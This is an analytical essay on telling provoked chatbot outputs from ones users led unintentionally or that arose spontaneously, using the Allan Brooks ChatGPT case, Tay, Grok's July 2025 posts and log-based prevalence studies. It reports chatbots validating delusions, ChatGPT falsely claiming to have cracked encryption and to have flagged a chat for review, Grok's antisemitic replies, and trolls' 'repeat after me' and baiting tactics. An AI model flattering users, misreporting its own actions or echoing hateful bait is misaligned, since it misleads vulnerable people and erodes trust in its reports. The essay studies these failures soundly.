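DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation based on the transcript, traces how this happened. Brooks said the usual ways of modeling the world seemed too flat for a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called the observation "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, saw this as the point where the chatbot's tone changed from accurate to flattering.

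ChatGPT went on to call his vague idea about numbers and time revolutionary. It then claimed to have cracked industry-standard encryption with his formula, though its programs had made little progress. It told him to warn the authorities, drafted the messages, and suggested that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the formulas and the code and found neither convincing.

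Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, which fits the finding by Mehta and colleagues that a chatbot's earlier messages keep a delusion going.

Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being real at close to 0%. The Times then gave excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 and asked each to write the next reply. Both went along with the story, much as ChatGPT had. Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini than the Times did, and the excerpts contained fewer than 20 messages, but the test suggests that most chatbots of the time could have misled him once the story was under way. It also suggests that people in his position could check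 a claim by putting it to a chatbot in a new chat with memory off.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read Brooks's whole conversation with ChatGPT. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that after Brooks saw through the delusion, ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no way of doing. Adler also found that OpenAI already had automatic detectors that could spot the excessive validation, but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version and that it had since improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025.

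### Four questions to ask about a transcript

These questions help separate an attack from unintended leading:

1. What did the user ask for? Someone who asks for a villain's speech and gets one has little to complain about.
2. Could an ordinary user have written these messages? The whole sequence matters, because each message may be innocent while the order shows a plan.
3. Did the chatbot go beyond the request? It may have added threats, instructions or declarations that nobody wanted.
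4. Did it continue after the user changed course? A user can change course by saying no, moving to another subject or asking whether any of this is true.

If the user asked for something bad and the chatbot only supplied it, the output was provoked. If the user sent ordinary messages and the chatbot then went further than the user asked, the user led it there without meaning to. The last two questions are about the chatbot's behavior, so the answers count against it even when the user had bad intentions. They are also why the two halves of Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing should be judged differently.

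Brooks was fairly clearly not attacking the chatbot. He asked for an explanation of pi and later for honest assessments of his ideas. Any curious person could have written his messages. ChatGPT went far beyond his requests when it gave him a mission to warn the world, and it kept the story going through more than 50 invitations to drop it.

The timing of hostile messages is a useful clue to whether a user meant to attack the chatbot. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for hostile wording. Attempts to override a chatbot's rules, together with aggressive demands and false claims of authority, appeared in 1.14% of opening messages but only 0.53% of second messages. Insults and threats became more common as conversations went on, rising from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of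 twelfth messages in conversations with at least 12 user messages. Pressure in the opening message therefore suggests a plan, while late anger more often suggests frustration, possibly with the chatbot's own mistakes.

This clue is weak in any single case. The conversations came from a site where people test and compare chatbots, and the search made many errors. A model that checked samples of the results classified 82% of the flagged override attempts as genuine, but only 30% of the flagged insults.

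### When readers disagree

Two careful readers can answer the four questions differently. One might think a novelist wrote the detective message in the table, while another might think a frightened person was using fiction to get a suspicion confirmed. Both could be right at different points in the conversation, since Mehta and colleagues noticed that some conversations seemed to begin as role-play and gradually turned into real belief.

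Trained readers disagree too. Three people labeled messages for Mehta and colleagues, using a definition that excluded jokes and fiction. Their agreement on users' messages was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zeng and colleagues compared two automatic detectors of user hostility and found agreement of only 0.12, largely because one detected attacks on the chatbot and the other detected toxic content of any kind. A company that counts "abusive users" could get very different totals depending on which detector it chose.

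Even clinicians disagreed about Brooks's state of mind. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His own therapist, who had met him, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Their disagreement shows how hard it is to judge a person's state of mind from what they typed, though neither was trying to decide whether he had attacked a chatbot.

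Sometimes the text doesn't show whether a user was attacking the chatbot or leading it without meaning to. McGill University describes a conversation in which a user with signs of delusion told Gemini that they were going to London's tallest building to share their message with the world. Gemini wished them "profound clarity". The messages came from researchers testing its limits, so the output was provoked. If someone in a mental health crisis had typed the same words, they would have led Gemini without meaning to. Gemini's failure to notice the danger would be equally serious in both cases.

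Asking users what they meant is of limited help, because both kinds of user have reasons to mislead. Someone trying to embarrass a company can claim to have been sincere, and someone ashamed of having believed a chatbot can claim to have been testing it. What the user did outside the conversation is better evidence. A dozen earlier chats with reworded versions of the same request suggest that the user was testing the chatbot. Brooks emailed government agencies and phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which is hard to explain unless he believed what ChatGPT had told him.

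## Judging reply bots that answer in public

A reply bot is a chatbot account that answers in public on a social platform when users address it. The best-known one is Grok, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers on X when someone puts "@grok" in a post. A reply bot may be answering a thread that dozens of people wrote, whereas only Allan Brooks and ChatGPT wrote the conversation that misled him.

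### From one tag to a crowd

Anyone with an account can prompt a reply bot. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 requests and replies from spring 2025, and 76.8% of the users had called on Grok only once.

The user who tags the bot often writes very little of the prompt. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 79.8% of requests were replies in an existing thread, and many requests are just "is this true?" According to the instructions for labeling such requests in *Fact-check?* (2026), this wording "carries no signal" without the post above it. The thread also matters when judging a bad reply, since a polite question may follow a page of abuse.

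In a private chat, the person who writes something inflammatory is also the person asking for an answer. In a public thread, a troll can write the inflammatory post and a puzzled stranger can tag the bot. The stranger then gets an output led by the troll's post, even though the troll may never have thought about the bot.

A reply bot's answer appears under the company's own account, so the company has in effect published it. A fake is easier to catch because readers can look for the post while it is still up. A bad answer is also much more embarrassing than the same words in a private chat.

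Hardly anyone sees a typical reply. The median reply in the spring sample had 44 views, and Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours and 95% had no reposts. A reply in which Grok recommended Adolf Hitler had about 50,000 views, according to Ars Technica's *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. Most people therefore see only a tiny sample of replies, selected because they are shocking.

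A shocking reply also encourages other people to provoke the bot, because it shows them that the bot can be made to write such things, and often how. They can try it in seconds. If they try in the same thread, the bot's context may include the earlier bad reply, which may make each new attempt more likely to succeed.

On the Chinese platform Weibo, a bot called Comment Robert replies to people's posts uninvited. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) describes a "Robert Victims Alliance" of over 390,000 members who share its odder replies. Few of them were probably trying to provoke it, but their collection can't show how often Robert is rude, because members are unlikely to share its ordinary replies.

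### Tay and "repeat after me"

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. It was supposed to sound like a teenage girl and get better at conversation by talking to people. It was soon denying the Holocaust and abusing women, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. In that time it had posted about 96,000 tweets, or roughly 100 a minute.

According to an IEEE Spectrum retrospective in the AI Incident Database, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account a few hours after the launch and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Many of them told Tay to "repeat after me", and it posted whatever came next. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, credits Davi Ottenheimer with spotting this trick in people's tweets, and its author then found evidence of it on 4chan's /pol/ board.

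Text that Tay repeated on command is almost no evidence of what Tay would have written on its own, because a user wrote it and Tay copied it. But the copying shows a serious design mistake, since Microsoft had let any stranger publish any sentence under the name of a Microsoft product.

The Verge searched through Tay's tweets and reported, in an article that the AI Incident Database preserves, that many of the nastiest were copies but some of the weirder ones weren't. One user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The question was harmless and Tay composed the reply itself, so this looks like a spontaneous output. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also describes Tay as first repeating offensive remarks and then generating them.

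Nobody has published how many tweets Tay copied and how many it composed, and Microsoft deleted many of the worst, so the share it composed is unknown. Tay also posted 96,000 tweets, enough for even a rare failure to occur several times. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of composing something vile in reply to an ordinary message, that many replies would have included about ten vile ones without any provocation from 4chan.

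The popular version of the story is that Twitter users taught Tay to be a Nazi. The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds:

- Microsoft did describe Tay as a learning system. Its first emailed statement, which Snopes (2016) quotes, attributed the inappropriate responses to Tay's behavior "as it learns".
- Reason (2016) argues that Tay drew on racist remarks when answering other people, which would mean that it had absorbed them.
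- Harvard's D3's *Tay* concludes only that a user's tweet was "likely" to have entered Tay's training data.
- According to *Tay AI Chatbot*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, it isn't publicly known whether the repeating was a built-in feature or something Tay had learned.

Tay could also have composed offensive replies because of text it was trained on before the launch. Comparing its answers to the same harmless questions early and late in the 16 hours would test this, but Microsoft hasn't published the logs needed.

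Microsoft soon changed its explanation from learning to sabotage. A day after the launch, a spokesperson blamed a "coordinated effort by some users", and by Friday the company was calling it a "coordinated attack". Reason objected that people don't need to coordinate to post silly things at a chatbot. The 4chan post shows some organizing, but a link and a suggestion fall well short of a planned operation, and plenty of people could have copied the trick after seeing it work. Whether or not users coordinated, most of the notorious tweets were provoked.

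In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, who ran the company's research division, apologized and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the trolls' attack. He was right to explain why the tweets appeared without implying that the trolls' actions excused the company. Lee also promised that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users.

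Tay returned five days later. Fortune (2016) reports that Microsoft said it had put the bot back online by mistake during testing, and that Tay posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. This was a malfunction, and nobody blamed trolls for it.

### Which of Grok's July 2025 posts answered bait

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend, the company added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it had good evidence for them, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). By July 8, Grok was praising Hitler. The table sorts Grok's best-known posts, using accounts by NPR, CBS News and Fortune (2025).

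| What Grok posted | What it was answering | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|
| Electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" | A user's question about politics, before the worst posts | Spontaneous, or led if the question was loaded |
| The woman in a screenshot was "Cindy Steinberg", who was celebrating children's deaths in the Texas floods, "and that surname? Every damn time" | A thread about the screenshot | Led, as far as anyone can tell |
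| People with such surnames "keep popping up" in extreme left-wing activism | Users who asked what the surname remark meant | Close to spontaneous |
| Hitler was the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" | A user who asked which 20th-century figure would suit "this problem" | Provoked |
| A recommendation of a second Holocaust | Neo-Nazi accounts that were goading it | Provoked |
| Violent rape stories | Users who asked for them | Provoked |

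The surname remark is the hardest to classify. The New York Times' *Musk's chatbot started spouting Nazi propaganda. That's not the worst part* (2025), an opinion article, explains that "Cindy Steinberg" was a fake account created to stir up outrage. So the thread did contain bait, but it was meant for human readers and was about the floods. In the accounts of the exchange, Grok itself brought up the surname.

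Grok's answers to follow-up questions count heavily against it. One user asked "What do you mean by that?", as any reasonable person would, and Grok replied with a set of antisemitic stereotypes. CBS News also reports that when users pointed out that Grok had the wrong woman, it sometimes admitted the error and then continued talking about Steinberg later in the same conversation.

The Hitler reply shows how recruiting works. Andrew Torba, the founder of the far-right platform Gab, had noticed the posts about the surname and written that "incredible things are happening". According to NPR, the question about the historical figure came in the comments under his post. The asker obviously wanted Grok to name Hitler, so the answer was provoked, but only by one leading question with no technical trick. Grok could have declined or named somebody else.

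People who shared the posts weren't always careful to distinguish provoked remarks from spontaneous ones. PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) reproduces a post on X claiming that Grok was praising Hitler and naming Jews "unprompted". That was wrong about the praise of Hitler, because a user had asked for a name, but much closer to the truth about the remark on the surname.

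### "Too compliant" and the code change

On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". That description fits the last three rows of the table well but fits the surname remark poorly.

xAI gave a longer account three days later. An update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning the software that prepares what the model receives before it answers, had been live for 16 hours. The update had brought back some old instructions, and the company stressed that it had nothing to do with the underlying language model. To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one piece at a time and check whether the fault goes away. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines it identified:

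- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply just like a human and keep things engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to match the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

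xAI's explanation is better than Musk's. People had presumably been baiting Grok since it arrived on X, but its instructions changed that week. A bot that copies the tone of a thread will also give a hateful reply to someone who asks an innocent question under hateful posts. xAI's explanation therefore shifts much of the blame from users to the company's own software, although Ha (2025), in *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’*, says it echoes Musk's remark.

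The historian Angus Johnston, whom Ha quotes, called the explanations "easily falsified" because Grok started the antisemitism itself in one of the most widely shared examples, with no earlier bigotry in the thread and several users arguing against it.

The timing also fits poorly with xAI's explanation. Grok stopped posting text on Tuesday afternoon, so a 16-hour window would have opened late on Monday night. But Grok's remarks about Democrats and about "Jewish executives" in Hollywood seem to have begun over the weekend, soon after xAI added the separate instruction about politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that instruction on Tuesday, which suggests that the company suspected it as well. Ablation is the right way to settle the question, but xAI published its conclusions without the experiments, so outsiders can't check whether those three lines were the whole cause.

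On July 8 xAI also limited Grok's public replies to images, then stopped those too, and announced that it would block hate speech before Grok posted it. Text replies later resumed.

The trouble continued after xAI released Grok 4 that week. A user asked which group was most responsible for mass migration to the West and demanded a one-word answer. The Times article reports that Grok answered "Jews". This was another "screenshot attack", but the demand for one word didn't force Grok to choose that word. Another version of Grok 4 gave its surname as Hitler, which xAI blamed on web searches that had turned up a meme about the earlier posts. So publicity about the earlier provoked replies had helped cause a bad answer to a simple question.

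### How often Grok's public replies are hostile or wrong

The largest published sample of Grok's behavior on X suggests that hostile replies are rare. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025 and ran Grok's replies through an automatic detector of toxic language. The detector flagged 366 replies, or 0.09% of them. Most were swearing or mild abuse, and none were threats.

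Three people then read all 366 toxic replies to see what had led to them. By this measure, nearly all were provoked or led. Some came after a user gave Grok a character to play, as when someone asked for a translation of a post about deadly floods in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words. Others came after a user swore at Grok and it swore back, sometimes while giving a sensible answer.

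But the detector also found no "identity attacks", its category for hatred of a group, in a sample that includes July 2025. There are at least three likely reasons:

- X had deleted many of the worst posts, and Migliarini and colleagues warn that their rate is a lower bound for this reason.
- They sampled July at half the usual rate, about 600 conversations a day. Mei and colleagues later counted about 13,000 Grok replies an hour, or over 300,000 a day. If July was similar, the sample caught perhaps one reply in every 200 to 500, and a burst of 100 hateful replies could easily have left no trace.
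- The detector looks for toxic wording. "He'd spot the pattern" contains no slur or swear word, and it is hateful only to a reader who knows what the pattern is supposed to be.

So 0.09% is a reasonable estimate of how often Grok swore at or insulted people over seven months, but a poor guide to its worst day. At 300,000 replies a day, that rate still comes to about 270 such replies.

Few people openly ask for abuse. Bobek and colleagues used a model to label requests, and it classed 0.4% as harassment, such as a request to make a person in a picture "bald and obese". The model matched human judgments only moderately well, and the data end in May 2025, before Grok's bad week. Milder hostility is more common. In the English-language exchanges that Mei and colleagues sampled between August and November, 13.5% involved a debate with Grok and 7.9% criticized it. They saw little flattery from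 Grok in these arguments, and it often stood by its answers. This is some evidence that Grok had become less eager to please than Musk described in July, though they didn't compare its behavior before and after.

Reply bots give wrong answers far more often than hateful ones, mostly to people who sincerely want to know something. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok in June 2025, when fake and recycled war footage was flooding X. Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected 1.67 million fact-checking requests to Grok or Perplexity's rival bot for *@Grok Is This True?* (2026). On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time.

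Grok wasn't necessarily wrong 45.5% of the time, because the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. A firmer figure is that in 13.6% of the posts both bots rated, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so at least one of them was badly wrong. The API versions of Grok came closer to the fact-checkers' ratings than the public bot did, so a test through the API may make the public bot look better than it is.

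Counting toxic words is also the wrong measure when the reply is a picture. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, collected 20,000 images that Grok posted in reply to 8,500 users in the last week of December 2025. Common words in users' requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini". The person harmed by a public bot often isn't the person who prompted it. Someone who asks for a picture of a woman with her clothes removed has provoked the output, but the woman in the photo has not, and the picture appears where her friends and employer can see it.

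### What to ask about a reply bot's output

The thread is the place to start, since anyone can scroll up from a public reply and see who wrote what. One question is whether the hateful idea first appears in a user's post or in the bot's, which is the point in dispute over the surname remark. It helps to check soon, because replies can disappear. When Mei and colleagues went back for Grok's replies after 48 hours, 15% were no longer retrievable, in most cases apparently because the user had deleted the request. A bot that searches the platform may also have used posts from outside the thread, and several users suspected that Grok was repeating material from far-right troll accounts.

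The next step is to find out how many people were trying to provoke the bot. A call to action on another site, like the 4chan post about Tay, is strong evidence of a crowd. So is a run of similar requests within a few minutes, or a popular post inviting people to try. The earliest bad reply is usually the most informative, because it came before the crowd. For Grok, the surname remark therefore deserves more attention than the praise of Hitler, although the praise was far more shocking.

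The last check is whether the bot also misbehaved in reply to neutral requests. Retrying the prompt later is as unreliable here as it was with AI Overviews, but the bot's other replies from the same hours may still be public, including those to people who asked about football or the weather. In May 2025, two months before the Hitler posts, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to users who had asked about other things. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, and in this case nobody could plausibly say that users had baited the bot.

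## Measuring how often ordinary users meet harmful outputs

Researchers can collect Grok's public replies and count the hostile ones, but most people talk to chatbots in private. The companies that run chatbots hold nearly all the logs of these private conversations, so other researchers rely on chats that users published or agreed to share.

### From logs to a rate

The procedure is much the same in every study:

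1. Draw a sample of logs, at random if possible.
2. Define the behavior, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
3. Label each conversation. People can do this for a few thousand logs, but a larger sample needs a model. (Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages.)
4. Compare some of the labels with careful human judgments.
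5. Report the rate with its unit, such as messages, conversations or weekly users.

Sharma and colleagues followed these steps with a random sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Among other things, they looked for "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs. They rated it from none to severe, and it was severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then labeled the remaining 110,233.

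Haiku also excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. This removes much of the provoked output, so the study is one of the better guides to ordinary use. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or 76 in every 100,000. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude told them over dozens of messages that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

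Users led Claude to most of these outputs. In the moderate and severe cases, they typically sought agreement and built on it when they got it, while Claude rarely made things up unprompted. The rating covers a conversation's potential effect on someone, whether or not it occurred. Signs that the user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. That figure is probably too low, since people who act on bad advice don't always come back to report it.

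Sharma and colleagues also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The more severe each condition was, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, though logs can't show which came first.

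About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. A company could therefore raise its overall rate without changing the chatbot, by giving users who program a separate app.

People can read the logs themselves when there are fewer of them. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025) studied a career advice chatbot, built on ChatGPT, that a European public employment service offered on its website. From 16,908 sessions in February and March 2024, they picked out the 1,863 most relevant and found 187 ethically sensitive ones among them. Those 187 are 1.1% of all sessions and 10% of the selected ones, but neither figure is a prevalence, because the sessions were selected for relevance. The researchers aimed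 to list the ways the chatbot failed its users, and they found 32.

### Labeling errors

When a behavior is rare, even a very good labeler can produce mostly false alarms. Take a million conversations with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, and a labeler that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
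| Harmless conversations | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The labeler classifies about 99.9% of conversations correctly, but only 8% of its flags are right. If a company used the share of flagged conversations as its rate of harmful outputs, it would report 0.109%, about 11 times the true rate.

Subtracting the expected false alarms requires knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the rate were estimated at 0.105% when it was really 0.1%, the same 1,090 flags would imply about 44 harmful conversations, fewer than half the real number. Checking the labeler on 10,000 harmless conversations wouldn't be precise enough, because it would produce about 10 false alarms on average and anywhere from 4 to 17 by chance.

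Having people read all 1,090 flagged conversations and discard the false positives works better, but it still misses the ten harmful conversations that the labeler didn't flag. A reader would have to read about 100,000 unflagged conversations to find one of them.

Zeng and colleagues found both false positives and missed cases in their study of hostile users. Their two detectors, a list of hostile phrases and OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 3.0% of user messages as mistreatment of the chatbot. Many of the flagged messages were fiction, quotations or requests for offensive material, and the corrected rate was 0.90%. But in a check of 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, four should have counted, so the corrected rate may be too low.

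The 0.076% for Claude has the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's labels with a person's on just 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The model matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In a separate test, the Haiku screening step discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

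Opus rated about 1,140 of 110,233 conversations, only 1%, as showing severe reality distortion. If it wrongly rated one conversation in 200 as severe, about half of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations couldn't detect an error rate that small. Opus may also have rated some severe cases as moderate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, and the check supports a figure only about as precise as "very roughly one in a thousand."

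### A user in crisis and a chatbot that fails them

A conversation in which someone talks about suicide is evidence about that person's condition, but it is evidence about the chatbot only once somebody has judged the reply. The best-known figures on this subject, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), are therefore easy to misread. The last column uses the figure of roughly 800 million weekly users from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

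| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign, so adding them up would count some people more than once. OpenAI called the figures its best current estimates and compared the measurement to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

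These figures don't show how many replies were bad. Many of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning may have received good ones. To count the bad replies, we would need to know how often ChatGPT fails in such conversations in everyday use, and the announcement doesn't include that rate. The company reported a cut of at least 65% for its October update, but we can't work out the rate from that, because a fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% are both cuts of 65%.

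OpenAI published absolute scores from a test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%. It would be wrong to apply the remaining 9% to the 1.2 million people, because the company chose test conversations that were likely to go badly and says the error rates don't represent average use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) attempts a similar calculation with the company's percentages and states its simplifying assumptions, such as treating ChatGPT's users as typical of every chatbot's. An estimate based on failures in hard cases is probably too high.

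Experts also disagree about what counts as a bad reply. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

The Claude study also mixes the user's condition with the chatbot's conduct, though less obviously. Sharma and colleagues based severe ratings for reality distortion on what Claude wrote, but their severe ratings for risk to users' moral judgments and actions mostly describe the user, for example someone who "systematically outsources moral judgment". Of their three main rates, the one for reality distortion is therefore the clearest evidence of how the chatbot behaved.

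Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures conduct more directly. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of those, users asked for advice on what to do in their own lives. A model then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them when it should have pushed back. The model found sycophancy in 9% of the advice conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

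Only 12% of the advice conversations were about relationships, but Claude was sycophantic in 25% of those, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic advice conversations. Claude was sycophantic 18% of the time when users argued with it, compared with 9% when they didn't, so users partly provoked this behavior too. Newer models did better when Anthropic tested them on old sycophantic chats, but those chats were selected because they were sycophantic, so the results don't measure everyday use.

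Anthropic's own research on Claude found flattery in 9% of advice conversations and the worst distortions of reality in 0.076% of all conversations. A critic could quote the first figure and a defender the second. As a share of all conversations, the flattery comes to about 0.5%.

### Toxic language in published chats

Outsiders can study chats that users have made public. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the Internet Archive to find shared links to 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. They ran two toxicity detectors on the conversations, the freely available model Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool. The table gives the share of conversations in which each detector found something toxic. The last column is the third column minus the first.

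| Detector | In a user's message | In the chatbot's answers | On either side | In the answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.7% | 3.0% | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI's tool | 6.8% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 2.6% |

Both detectors found more toxicity in users' messages than in the chatbots' answers, but one found nearly twice as much in the answers as the other. The results also depend on the threshold for toxicity. The researchers used a low one, counting a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may help explain why they found toxic language in 3.7% to 6.3% of Grok's answers, while the study of Grok's public replies on X found it in 0.09%.

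The last column comes closest to how often ordinary users meet toxic answers without asking for them. In most conversations with a toxic answer, a detector had also flagged the user. Yan and colleagues found that users who were more toxic got more toxic answers on all five services, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.66. Even the 0.9% to 2.6% in the last column probably includes answers that people wanted, because a user can politely ask for a violent story.

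Two older collections show how much the share of toxic user messages depends on who the users are. WildChat's creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M, the source of the chats that Zeng and colleagues searched, holds a million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. The same OpenAI tool flagged 6.05% of user messages as toxic in WildChat, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.9% in the shared links.

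Many of the people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were testing the models, and some were trying to make them misbehave. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which users harassed the model ranged from 0.54% for Anthropic's Claude 1 to 7.21% for the small open model fastchat-t5-3b. The models had mostly attracted different kinds of users. Harassment varied most in users' opening messages, before the models had replied. The rate in those messages varied about 36-fold between models, or 15-fold without duplicates, while the rate after a reply varied about sevenfold.

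Much of the rule-breaking was copied and pasted. The phrase list flagged 6,403 attempts to override the models' rules, but these contained only 2,199 distinct texts, and one popular template accounted for 191 of them. Although the logs are a good record of what people tried on chatbots in 2023, they are a poor guide to what ordinary users, such as someone asking for a recipe, encounter in 2026.

### What the logs leave out

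Yan and colleagues suspect that users mostly publish chats they consider appropriate or valuable, which would make harmful outputs less common in shared links than in private chats. That seems likely for most shared chats, but people also publish replies because they are shocking, so shared links could overrepresent the rarest and worst replies.

People who know that researchers will read their chats may behave better. But WildChat's users, who had agreed to publication, wrote twice as many toxic messages as the people who shared links. Free access may have attracted people who wanted to keep such messages off their own accounts.

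Conversations in public logs are also short. Those in WildChat average 1.6 turns and those published through shared links average 4.6, while ChatGPT misled Allan Brooks for three weeks. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test built on WildChat, mostly scores replies to opening messages, but it also includes 229 conversations of two to five turns that began without problems and went wrong later, which a study of first replies alone would miss.

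Chats that users delete, or hold in a temporary mode, may never reach a sample. People have the most reason to delete conversations that embarrassed or frightened them, so samples probably miss more of the cases that researchers want to find. To measure how their rates had changed over a year, Sharma and colleagues had to use chats that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps standard conversations for a limited time. The rates rose, particularly after May 2025, but the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed too.

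The company that holds the data also defines what counts as harmful, and it has an interest in reporting a low rate. Sharma and colleagues published their labeling instructions, so other researchers can criticize them or apply them elsewhere, but only Anthropic can rerun the study on Claude's logs. In both Anthropic studies, Claude models graded Claude's conversations, and a model may fail to flag the same kinds of harmful answers that it tends to write.

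OpenAI publishes less about its methods. It warned that the percentages it reports might "change materially" as it refined its definitions, and that future figures might not be comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) gives usage data only as totals and only for individual plans. Outsiders almost never get a random sample of conversations, although a court has ordered OpenAI to hand over ChatGPT logs in a copyright lawsuit.

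Overall rates can also hide higher rates among the people most at risk. The October 2025 figures, for example, don't separate teenagers from adults. Chakarian (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI has since released its first report on teenagers' use.

### Messages, conversations and people

A rate per message can fail to show that harm is concentrated in a few users. Suppose 10,000 people each send 20 messages in a week, and 200 of the 200,000 replies are harmful. The rate is 0.1% whether 200 people get one harmful reply each or ten people get 20 each. The second case is surely worse, but telling the two apart requires a rate per user and the number of harmful replies each affected user received.

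A rate per conversation has a similar problem, because it would count Brooks's whole exchange with ChatGPT once, the same as a question about boiling eggs. Keeping one conversation per user, as Anthropic did, stops heavy users from dominating the sample but discards most of their conversations.

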